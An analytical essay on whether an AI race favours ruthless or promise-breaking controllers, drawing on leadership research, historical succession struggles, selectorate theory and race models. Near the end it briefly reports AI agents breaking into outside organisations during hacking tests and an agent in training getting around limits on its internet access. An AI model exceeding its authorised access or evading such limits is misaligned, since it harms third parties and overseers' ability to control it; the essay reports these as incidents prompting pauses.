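People don't usually grant influence to dominant individuals willingly, but *Rebels with a cause* notes that people become more willing to do so during economic uncertainty and competition between groups. An AI race could bring both, through lost jobs and rivalry between states.

*When the appeal of a dominant leader* (Kakkar and Sivanathan, 2017) is the largest study of economic uncertainty. In a preliminary survey, Americans rated Donald Trump as more dominant than Hillary Clinton (5.5 against 4.7) and less prestigious (3.5 against 4.7). On the day of the last 2016 presidential debate, Kakkar and Sivanathan asked 750 other Americans how they planned to vote. People in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton, after allowing for their politics and income. In a second study of 1,403 Americans,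 people in such areas wanted a more dominant and less prestigious leader for their own town.

The third study combined survey answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries with unemployment figures. Where unemployment had risen, people were more favourable to "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Kakkar and Sivanathan suggest that hard times make people feel they have lost control of their lives, and that they look to a forceful leader to get it back.

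The worldwide effect was tiny. Each unit of change in unemployment moved the average answer by about 0.01 on a four-point scale, and the feeling of lost control accounted for only a few percent of that effect. The question is also more about dictatorship than personality. In the same international survey, people who feared losing their jobs or had gone short of food were also more in favor of experts making decisions instead of the government. Hardship may therefore make people want firmer leadership of any kind.

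It isn't clear that Trump rose through dominance as Henrich and Gil-White define it, since voters freely elected him and many of them admired him. Liberals in the preliminary survey tended to see Trump as domineering, while conservatives tended to see Clinton that way. The supporters and rivals of an AI founder would probably disagree in the same way. Someone who threatens outsiders may be winning prestige among his own people, who see him as their protector.

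In an AI race, needing public support may not keep domineering people out, because people who are frightened enough may choose one. Kakkar and Sivanathan, quoted in Boing Boing's *Study finds that people vote for strongman "dominance" leaders* (2017), say it is unclear why such leaders would want to reduce the threats that got them into office. By the same reasoning, a controller who owed his position to economic fear might prefer to give people payments he could withdraw rather than an income they could count on.

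### What an AI race rewards at each stage

A new AI company has little except its founder's reputation. Good researchers can work elsewhere and investors can fund someone else, so the founder has to earn their trust, and prestige matters most at this stage. But they need only trust the founder to treat *them* well. Researchers want interesting work, credit and a share of the company, while investors want to get rich. An investor might even prefer a founder who is ruthless with everyone else. Prestige among a few thousand researchers and investors is therefore weak evidence of goodwill towards eight billion strangers, who have no say in whether the company gets started.

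Computing power matters more as the company grows, and suppliers of chips and electricity mainly need to know that the company can pay. Once it has far more computing power than its competitors, researchers who want to work on the best systems have to work there. They may still admire the founder, but if they stopped, they would now find it harder to leave. The founder's influence over them began as prestige and has become partly dominance, even if the founder never threatens anybody.

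Secrecy makes prestige less reliable, because people can withdraw their admiration only if they learn that a leader no longer deserves it. A founder with a good reputation could keep it for years after starting to behave badly in private. A company may still have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping its models from thieves or a hostile state.

The need for public permission favours prestige over dominance. Governments can block data centres, demand inspections or stop a project, so companies benefit if voters and officials trust them. A company may need this trust more as AI becomes more alarming, which would make prestige important again late in the race. However, a government that fears a foreign rival may back whoever seems most likely to win. Some officials may want a forceful partner, while others will prefer someone they can control, which would count against the most domineering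 candidates.

The leading company may eventually be able to decide who else can use the best AI. It could cut off competitors, buy up the chips they need, or offer access only to firms and governments that cooperate. This is a clear case of dominance, because others comply to keep access to something they need. Leaders who are willing to use this power may beat those who hesitate.

The shift from prestige to dominance might also change who wants the job. Carrier Management reports that organisations with large gaps in power appeal to people motivated by dominance, while people motivated by prestige do best in fairly flat ones. If a small, open laboratory became a guarded project with a strict chain of command, its original leaders might find it less attractive, and someone who liked giving orders might replace them.

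The early stages could still improve the odds of a generous winner, but the later stages could cancel that improvement. As an invented example, suppose half of all would-be founders are generous and half only pretend to be. If researchers and investors back 80 percent of the generous ones and 40 percent of the pretenders, two-thirds of the founders who get started will be generous. But if pretenders are then twice as likely to get through the later stages, because they are willing to threaten and deceive people, the proportion of generous winners falls back to half.

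AI could remove the need for prestige on both sides. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, people defer to experts so that they can learn from them, but nobody would need to learn from the controller if AI knew more than any person did. The controller, in turn, would no longer need anything from followers. Because the controller would also hold everything that other people needed, even the gentlest controller would have a position of dominance, whether they wanted it or not.

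This would probably happen gradually. For a while the project might need only a few dozen engineers, then perhaps a handful of people with the right passwords. Any of them could refuse to cooperate, so their trust would still matter. But as the group shrinks, its members' loyalty becomes easier to buy, and they have less reason to insist that everyone else gets a share.

### A founder everyone trusted

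A hypothetical founder leaves a company to start her own, and 200 researchers follow her because they trust her. Investors back her for the same reason. She earns $1 billion a year and is known for giving about 1 percent of it, or $10 million, to the world's poor.

In the earlier algebra, she acts like someone who puts a weight of 0.01 on others. Suppose only 0.0001 of this is real goodwill, and the other 0.0099 comes from the benefits of a good reputation, which helps her keep her staff, raise money and stay on good terms with the government.

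Over the next few years, AI takes over the research, and the company earns so much that she can buy out her investors. After it has also made her safe from governments and rivals, she controls an output of $10,000 trillion a year. She no longer has practical reasons to seem generous, so only the weight of 0.0001 remains. She gives everyone on Earth about $125 a year, whereas a founder whose entire weight of 0.01 was real would give them about $12,400.

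This founder has as much goodwill as she ever had, and so does the junior employee who stops being considerate once she is promoted. The founder may not have lied to the researchers either. Many people who succeed by being decent have never had to find out how they would behave if decency stopped helping them.

The cheap-sharing argument could still hold here, since the founder still has some real goodwill and enough growth would make up for how little she has. But if she had been generous only to gain rank, she would give nothing however rich she became.

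A founder who loved admiration for its own sake might keep giving even after she no longer needed staff or investors, because she would still enjoy the gratitude. Before victory, nobody could tell these founders apart by the $10 million alone.

### How to tell real generosity from a performance

A very large gift might not be good evidence of sincerity in an AI race, because the prize is so large. Suppose that winning is worth $10 trillion to a founder, and that giving away $10 billion would improve her chance of winning by one percentage point. The gift would bring an expected benefit of $100 billion, ten times what she gave, so even someone with no goodwill would make it.

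Prestige also depends on what people believe about a leader, and they can be wrong. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that prestige in such groups was unrelated to people's knowledge of the task. If groups can misjudge who knows the most, they can presumably also misjudge who cares the most, since caring is harder to test than knowledge. A person who talks about their giving may get far more prestige than someone who quietly gives more.

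Better evidence comes from situations in which people had little to gain from being generous. Founders often win small contests long before they could win a large one. For example, a founder might gain enough votes to overrule the investors, or become so important to a project that nobody dares to fire her. If she then treats investors and staff much worse than she did when she needed them, her earlier kindness was probably a means to an end. If she treats them just as well, that is encouraging, though she may still need a good reputation with other people.

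How a person behaved before anyone expected AI to be so valuable is also informative, because they were less likely to be performing for a prize nobody had imagined. Willingness to give up control, and not only money, is informative too. A founder who gives other people real power to remove her has accepted a risk that a performer would want to avoid.

An act is stronger evidence of generosity when generous people are much more likely than pretenders to do it. If 90 percent of generous founders and 80 percent of pretenders would make a large public donation, seeing one should raise our confidence that a founder is generous from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. If 60 percent of generous founders but only 15 percent of pretenders would secretly pay a former employee's medical bills, learning that a founder did so should raise our confidence from 50 to 80 percent.

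Secret kindness stops being good evidence once founders expect people to look for it, because a founder who is pretending can arrange for it to leak. Unkindness is harder to hide from the people who suffer it. Former employees, early partners and defeated rivals know how a founder treats people who are no longer useful, although some will have grudges.

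## Succession struggles and the rulers they produced

Some rulers killed their brothers to get the throne, while others inherited it as eldest sons. If violent contests select for people who won't share, the killers should have treated their subjects worse than the heirs did. We can roughly test this against history, as long as we don't confuse violence towards rivals with meanness towards subjects. A sultan who strangled his brother may still have fed the poor, which is all the cheap-sharing argument requires.

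### The Ottoman law of fratricide

In the early Ottoman Empire, any son of a sultan could claim the throne. After the conqueror Timur captured Bayezid I in 1402, the sultan's sons fought a civil war that lasted until 1413. Mehmed II had his infant brother killed when he took power in 1451. To prevent more civil wars, a law code attributed to him allowed whichever son became sultan to kill his brothers for the sake of public order. According to the code, most religious scholars approved.

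The law's purpose made some sense, because disputed successions can be terrible for ordinary people. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) covers 28 states over 800 years and focuses on monarchs who died naturally, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. Acharya and Lee argue in *Path Dependence in European Development* that wars of succession also destroyed state institutions and held back development long afterwards. A sultan who killed his brothers could therefore believe that he was sparing his subjects a war.

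Mehmed III, the most notorious example, had nineteen brothers strangled when he became sultan in 1595, some of them small children. He had taken the throne unopposed, without having to beat them in a contest. By then sultans sent only their eldest son to govern a province, which made that son the obvious heir. Mehmed's father had killed five of his own brothers in 1574, and another prince in Mehmed's place would probably have done the same, so the nineteen deaths are much better evidence of the custom than of how Mehmed differed from other men.

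Selim I is a better example of a ruthless winner. In 1512 he forced his father to abdicate, with the support of the palace infantry, and then defeated and killed two brothers. His son Suleiman had no surviving brothers to fight when he succeeded in 1520, and became famous for his laws and charitable foundations. Yet Suleiman later had one of his own sons strangled on suspicion of plotting, so taking the throne without a fight didn't make him gentle with rivals.

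The custom weakened after 1603, when Ahmed I came to the throne as a boy and let his brother Mustafa live. Mustafa succeeded him in 1617, and over the following decades it became usual for the oldest male in the dynasty to take the throne. Murad IV still killed three brothers in the 1630s, but most princes now spent their lives confined to the palace.

If fratricide had been selecting for harsh rulers, subjects should have fared better once the Ottomans confined princes instead of killing them. There is little sign that they did, although wars, rebellions and a debased currency would have made life hard under any sultan. Princes who had spent decades in confinement also had no experience of governing, so the change affected the sultans' competence as well as their character. The sultans weren't very safe either, since palace factions or rebels removed six of the nine men who took the throne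 between 1617 and 1703.

### When it pays to kill a defeated rival

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *The Killing Game* (2015) explains such killings without assuming that the killers were cruel. In its model, whoever wins a fight for the throne can execute or spare the loser, and a loser who is spared will try again. Executing him gives the winner a quiet period but also a reputation as a killer, and whoever eventually overthrows the winner may be too frightened to spare him.

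An invented example shows the tradeoff in sparing a defeated rival. Suppose a winner who spares his rival has a 30 percent chance of losing the throne within ten years, while one who kills his rival has a 10 percent chance, and that new rulers spare a merciful predecessor four times out of five but always execute one who killed his rival. The merciful winner then has a 6 percent chance of a violent death (0.3 × 0.2), compared with 10 percent for the killer. Killing the rival therefore makes sense for a winner who mainly wants to keep power, but not for one who mainly wants to stay alive.

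If new rulers execute every predecessor, merciful or not, sparing rivals no longer makes a winner safer. The merciful winner's chance of a violent death rises to 30 percent, which gives even a mild man a strong reason to kill. In the model, whether a winner kills depends on what earlier winners did, so the same person might execute his rivals in one country and pension them off in another.

We can't infer much about a ruler's goodwill from his killing rivals where every ruler did. We learn more if he killed them where custom allowed mercy, or spared them where it didn't. In the model, a controller whom no one could challenge also has no reason to kill anyone, because a defeated rival could never try again. Any killing would then come from spite or mistaken fear.

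### Aurangzeb and Stalin

The Mughal emperors of India had no fixed order of succession either. When Shah Jahan fell ill in 1657, his four sons went to war. Aurangzeb allied himself with his brother Murad, defeated their eldest brother Dara, and then imprisoned Murad. He had both Dara and Murad executed. The fourth brother fled and died abroad. Shah Jahan recovered, but Aurangzeb kept him locked in Agra's fort until he died in 1666.

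Aurangzeb's treatment of his subjects was more mixed than his treatment of his family. Early in his reign he opened free kitchens during a famine and abolished many taxes, although local officials often went on collecting them. In 1679 he brought back a tax on non-Muslims. His great-grandfather Akbar, who inherited the throne at thirteen without killing any brothers, had abolished that tax in 1564. This contrast fits the idea that bloody contests produce less generous rulers, but it involves only two emperors, who also differed in religious outlook and political needs. Shah Jahan complicates the comparison because he had several male relatives killed when he took power in 1628 but also fed the hungry during a famine.

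The historian Munis Faruqui argues in *The Princes of the Mughal Empire* (2012) that the contests made princes build wide networks of supporters long before the fighting began. A prince who was stingy with soldiers and nobles would have had few of them on his side when his father fell ill. The contest thus rewarded both betraying brothers and being generous to useful people, but it gave a prince much less reason to care about a peasant who couldn't fight.

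Stalin rose to power in a party that had no rule for replacing its leader. As general secretary from 1922, he controlled many appointments and filled posts with people who owed him their careers. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. By 1929 he had beaten all of them, mostly through votes, alliances and control of appointments. He had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938, and an agent murdered Trotsky in 1940.

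Stalin's victory was disastrous for ordinary people. He forced peasants onto collective farms, and his government kept taking and exporting grain during the famine of 1932–33, which killed more than five million people. Bukharin had opposed forcing the peasants, so they would probably have fared better under him. But Trotsky, who had proposed putting workers under military discipline in 1920, might also have been harsh in power. The contest may have favoured Stalin because he was better at intrigue than his rivals, who may not have been especially kind themselves.

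Most of Stalin's killing of old rivals came years after he had beaten them, which counts against the view that rulers calm down once they have won. A supporter of that view could answer that Stalin never felt safe. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin describe how repression can make such a ruler worse. Repression makes him less likely to be removed but makes removal worse for him if it happens, so he comes to prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. He then makes worse decisions, and better-informed officials can't stop him. They mention Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation as disasters of this kind.

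Loyal and competent AI would spare a controller this choice, but it wouldn't help people whom he was willing to starve.

### Kings who only had to be born first

Individual cases can support almost any theory of rulers, so it helps to look at many. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In some states, the king's eldest son inherited the throne (primogeniture). In others, the throne went to the king's oldest brother, or nobles elected a king, usually from the royal family. The paper counts a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

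| How the throne passed on | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years |
| By election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years |
| To the oldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years |

States with primogeniture might have been calmer for other reasons, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared monarchs' risk of deposition while controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The risk was still 63 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. Comparing periods within the same state gave a similar figure, about 65 percent. This is fairly good evidence that primogeniture itself reduced the risk, although only 12 states changed their succession rule during the years studied.

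Their explanation is that a king without an heir gives his nobles little reason to stay loyal, because they can't count on any reward after he dies. An adult heir solves that problem but may not want to wait for the throne, while a young son can wait longer. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons.

A ruler's relatives seem to have been less dangerous than the Ottoman practice of killing brothers would suggest. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) studied 27 European monarchies and found that relatives protected rulers against challenges from other nobles, and that male relatives reduced the risk of civil war. So killing one's brothers wasn't the only way to keep a throne, and under different rules it might have been a mistake.

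Fierce contests didn't produce the strongest states in the long run either. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers gave states adult rulers who were readier for battle. Yet in Kokkonen and Sundell's data, all 11 states that kept those systems throughout the period lost their independence, mostly to conquest. Of the 19 that always used primogeniture, 10 survived, and only one of the other nine was conquered.

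None of these studies measured whether kings were generous. Even if subjects did better under primogeniture, we couldn't tell why, because primogeniture both chooses rulers by birth instead of by struggle and makes them more secure. Evidence that such kings were kinder would support the selection argument and Seth Herd's argument about secure power equally well.

### Able kings and growing economies

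Primogeniture comes closer than most systems to the lottery that earlier sections compared with a contest. European states got both brilliant and hopeless kings because heirs inherited by birth, largely regardless of their ability to rule. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) used this to test whether a ruler's personal qualities affected his country. They studied 339 reigns in 13 states, using ratings that the biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913. Woods had judged 123 of the rulers clearly capable and 128 clearly incapable, and had also rated how well each state did.

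Ratings like these can be circular, since a historian may call a king clever because his country prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore looked at inbreeding, which lowers mental ability, an effect royal families of the time didn't understand. After generations of marriages between relatives, Carlos II of Spain was as inbred as a child of two siblings. He couldn't govern, and Spain declined. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, was much less inbred, and Spain did well under him.

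Across the whole sample, an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability, as predicted from inbreeding, improved the state's rating by 0.8 standard deviations and expanded its territory by 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent. The ruler's ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other institutions limited the ruler's power.

That last finding is the main reason these results matter for the question of sharing, since a ruler's personal qualities affect everyone else far more when nobody can restrain him. But Ottinger and Voigtländer measured intelligence, and Woods had tried to leave moral traits out of his ratings. Conquering a neighbour could raise a king's score while making many people miserable. Able kings did tend to improve general living conditions, law and order, and trade, though they may have done so to have more to tax. A controller could leave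 most practical problems to AI, so differences in intelligence might matter less among controllers than they did among kings, but differences in what they wanted would matter just as much.

More recent rulers provide some evidence about material welfare. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The logic of hereditary rule*, studied 2,097 leaders in 197 countries between 1874 and 2004, counting a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. In countries with weak limits on the leader's power, economic growth was about 1.03 percentage points a year higher under hereditary leaders than under other leaders, who averaged 0.89 percent. Over 20 years, that difference would mean growth of about 46 percent instead of 19 percent. Where limits were strong, heredity made no clear difference.

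This result is weak evidence that people who inherit power treat subjects better than people who fight for it, because the comparison group contains every leader whose parents and grandparents hadn't led the country, including elected presidents as well as generals who seized power. Besley and Reynal-Querol also warn against reading the result as cause and effect. Growth is also a poor measure of generosity, because a ruler can preside over a boom and keep most of the proceeds.

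Their own explanation is about incentives rather than character. A leader wants his child to succeed him, and influential people will accept the child only if the leader governs well, so he makes the effort. In support, they find that ruling families are more likely to lose power when growth has been poor. A controller who could install any successor he liked, or who expected to live for thousands of years and didn't want one, would not have this reason to govern well.

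### Augustus, who killed his way up and then gave

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, is a good counterexample to the idea that ruthless winners don't share. He was eighteen when Julius Caesar, who had adopted him in his will, was assassinated in 44 BC. The next year he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Ancient writers put the victims, including the orator Cicero, in the hundreds or thousands. Augustus later drove one ally into retirement and defeated the other, Mark Antony, who killed himself. He also had Antony's eldest son killed, and Cleopatra's teenage son Caesarion, who she said was Caesar's.

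Augustus then gave away enormous sums. In an account of his own achievements, he says he repeatedly gave 400 sesterces each to at least 250,000 ordinary people in Rome. Each gift was a little under half of a legionary's annual pay of 900 sesterces. He also says he paid for land for his veterans and, in a year of shortage, bought grain for the city with his own money. The account is a boast, but other ancient writers also describe him as a lavish giver.

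Augustus was generous long before he was safe, so security can't fully explain his generosity. His mercy came later. The philosopher Seneca thought Augustus was mild in old age only because his cruelty had worn itself out. Herd would probably say instead that Augustus was mild because he no longer had enemies to fear.

Augustus's gifts didn't reach most of his subjects. The empire had perhaps 50 million inhabitants, so 250,000 people were about 0.5 percent of them. Those people lived where a riot could threaten him, and the veterans who received land had the skills to fight for someone else. Much of the money came from the conquest of Egypt, whose people may not have seen him as generous.

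One gift is harder to explain as an attempt to buy support. When earthquakes struck the province of Asia, in what is now western Turkey, Augustus paid its taxes for a year with his own money, according to the historian Cassius Dio. The people there could hardly have overthrown him. He may have wanted the province to recover so that it could pay taxes again, or enjoyed the gratitude, or simply acted out of goodwill. His example at least shows that someone who murders rivals to gain power can still give freely to people who don't threaten it.

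### Sharing with the people a ruler needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, explains much of this without referring to character. It argues that leaders share with whoever keeps them in power. The "selectorate" is everyone who could in principle have a say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the smaller group whose support he needs. In a large democracy the coalition may include millions of voters, while a military dictator may need only a few dozen officers.

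The size of the coalition a leader needs affects what kind of goods he provides. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend on his supporters. If he needs 100 people, he can give each of them $10 million. If he needs 10 million people, he can give each only $100. He will then do better to build roads or clean up the water, if that is worth more than $100 to each supporter. People outside the coalition also benefit, because they use the same roads and water.

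We can also work out how much he has to share, using a simplified version of the theory. Let n be the number of people in the selectorate and k the number in the coalition. The leader has revenue R each year and gives each supporter z. A challenger can promise the supporters everything in his first year, or R/k each. After that he will choose a new coalition, and each of them has only a k/n chance of being in it. If supporters value next year's income at δ times this year's, they stay loyal when

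z/(1 − δ) ≥ R/k + (k/n) · δz/(1 − δ)

The left side is what the current leader will pay them over the years, and the right side is what they can expect from the challenger. The smallest share of revenue that keeps them loyal is

kz/R = (1 − δ)/(1 − δk/n)

At δ = 0.9, a leader who needs the support of 1 percent of the selectorate has to share about 10 percent of the revenue. That share rises to about 18 percent for a leader who needs half of the selectorate and about 53 percent for one who needs 90 percent. Leaders keep the most when many people could replace any supporter, because each supporter is afraid of being left out next time.

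The theory accounts for many of the rulers discussed here. Mughal princes were generous to people who could fight for them, and Augustus gave most often to soldiers and the citizens of Rome. Leopold II, one of the theory's standard examples, needed broad support in Belgium and almost none in the Congo. Hayek might still be right that dictatorships promote bad people, but the theory implies that decent people in the same jobs would share almost as narrowly.

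Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also found statistical support by comparing many countries. But Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of these results disappear when the analysis properly controls for democracy. Countries with large coalitions are nearly always democracies, which also have courts, a free press and other things that might make leaders share.

Character also matters. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a ruler's personal qualities clearly had large effects on the state. They also cite research by Jones and Olken on leaders who died naturally or in accidents after the Second World War. Economic growth changed after those deaths, although the countries' institutions presumably hadn't changed at the same time.

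Selectorate theory predicts that a controller who needs no one's support to stay in power has no political reason to provide roads, medicine or food to anybody, because he has no coalition to reward. But under the theory, a leader can spend whatever he doesn't need for staying in power as he likes, which for this controller would be everything. Some leaders have spent this surplus on the public.

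So although selectorate theory gives character a small role in ordinary politics, it implies that character alone would decide how much a controller of advanced AI shares. That would depend on how much weight he put on others and whether he wanted to stand above them, as in the earlier algebra. If the theory is mostly right, rulers' past generosity is also weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks, because they have always needed support. Their stinginess is likewise weaker evidence of selfishness, since a king who spent everything on his barons may have been too frightened to spend it on anyone else.

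The theory predicts that a controller who still needed a few engineers and guards would make them very rich and have little reason to give anything to the public. If he placed a weight of 0.01 on other people's welfare, he might still become generous once he no longer had to outbid anyone for his guards' loyalty. But everyone else would have to live through the years before then, and his guards might not want him to start sharing.

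## Whether an AI race favours those least bound by commitments

Past rulers mostly shared with people whose support they needed, but AI companies may one day not need the support of the people they have made promises to. They have promised to slow down if their systems become dangerous, and to give away much of what they earn. If companies that keep such promises tend to lose to companies that break them, whoever ends up controlling advanced AI is unlikely to keep theirs.

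### A race won by skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

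A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Capabilities vary evenly between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one in which teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. Each of n teams then wins 1/n of the time. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The two effects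 balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, so

s = µ/(e·n)

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. At µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

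| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does. They also found, to their surprise, that disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind.

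The model doesn't show that careless teams win, though. All the teams have the same enmity and the same lack of scruples, so although the race makes them all behave worse, the most capable team still wins in all three cases, as it would if none of them skimped on safety.

The result changes if the teams differ. Suppose two teams don't know anyone's capability, µ is 1, and one team has an enmity of 1 while the other's is 0.5. Solving the model again shows that the more hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and the milder one about 0.78, and that the hostile team wins about 60 percent of the time. A race like this favours whoever most hates losing. That could be someone with a strong positional preference, but it could also be an idealist convinced that a rival's victory would ruin the world.

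### What keeping a promise costs

To adapt the model to promises, suppose two developers each have a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them keeps a promise that slows it down by 0.1. It then wins only if its capability is more than 0.1 above its rival's. If we plot one developer's capability against the other's, the possible outcomes fill a square with sides of length 1, and the promise-keeper's wins fill a triangle whose two short sides are 0.9 long. The promise-keeper therefore wins (1 − 0.1)²/2 = 40.5 percent of the time.

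Keeping promises is a bigger disadvantage against more rivals. Against four developers who promised nothing, the promise-keeper wins 0.9⁵/5, or about 12 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent. A lone promise-breaker among four promise-keepers wins about 30 percent of the time. But if capabilities vary between 0 and 2, the same handicap matters less, and the promise-keeper wins about 45 percent of two-way races.

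Promises can also help a developer win, because trust helps it recruit. If a promise attracts researchers who add 0.15 to a developer's capability, the developer has a net advantage of 0.05 and wins about 55 percent of the time. The promise improves the developer's chances whenever those researchers add more than 0.1.

A developer that breaks its promises can also put itself at risk. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, but careless ones bear the risk of an accident themselves. In our two-way race, the promise-breaker's advantage would disappear if it had a 16 percent chance of an accident that knocked it out of the race.

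Whether people take such risks seems to depend partly on whether they are winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and their general attitude to risk couldn't explain everything they did. If developers behave similarly, a race may push some to break promises they would otherwise have kept, as well as favouring those already willing to break them. A developer with a comfortable lead could keep every promise and still win, while an equally honest rival broke its promises under the pressure of falling behind. However, the experiment used a simplified game, in which players had far less to lose than a real developer would.

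### Promises to slow down

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticises similar reasoning in an essay Dario Amodei published in January 2026. He reads Amodei as committing himself to the race because others will go ahead regardless.

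In the model's terms, Anthropic would now accept the handicap only if it were far enough ahead to win anyway. Its argument isn't obviously a pretext, because a pause by one company might do little good if the others carried on. But competition was the main pressure that could have made the original promise hard to keep, and the company dropped the promise as competition intensified.

Both leading companies nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),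 it announced that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

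These decisions show that companies in the middle of a race will sometimes give up speed and revenue. They are weaker evidence that the companies keep promises against their own interests, because each had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose product attacks strangers may face lawsuits, new laws and frightened customers. A developer with no scruples might have paused too, though perhaps for less time. Anthropic paused some work six months after dropping its promise to pause, so a company's written commitments may not predict its behaviour well.

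In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the outside evaluators. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

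Anthropic kept to this position when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will accept the evaluators but won't slow down alone. He adds that its business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

A promise that binds all developers equally puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. If both developers in our example bear the 0.1, each wins half the time, but it is hard to hold both to the promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can either race or hold back while safety research catches up. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. When the risk is high, holding back is an equilibrium and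 racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. Patience and faster safety research favour holding back, but racing by both firms can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can develop.

Outside evaluators could help by showing each company what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. These findings are compatible because companies need to see each other's progress to honour an agreement, but without an agreement the same information can tempt them to gamble. Evaluators are therefore more useful as part of an enforceable deal, but Altman and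 Amodei had only exchanged public statements.

The record doesn't yet show that breaking promises of restraint decides who wins. Anthropic weakened its promise and stayed near the front, but it was already there before, and both companies paused in the same months. Promises have, however, become more conditional on what rivals do. This should reduce the selection effect, since a company that slows down only when others do never bears the disadvantage alone. It also makes the promises less useful to anyone hoping that one careful company will slow down on its own.

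### Promises to share

A promise to share AI wealth differs from a promise of restraint because it mostly falls due after the race. A developer that promises to give away half its winnings can move just as fast as one that promises nothing. In our example its handicap is zero, and it wins half the time whether or not it means to keep its word. The race therefore selects less strongly against promises to share than against promises of restraint. Sincere sharers needn't fall behind, but we also learn little about a developer's sincerity from the fact that it won.

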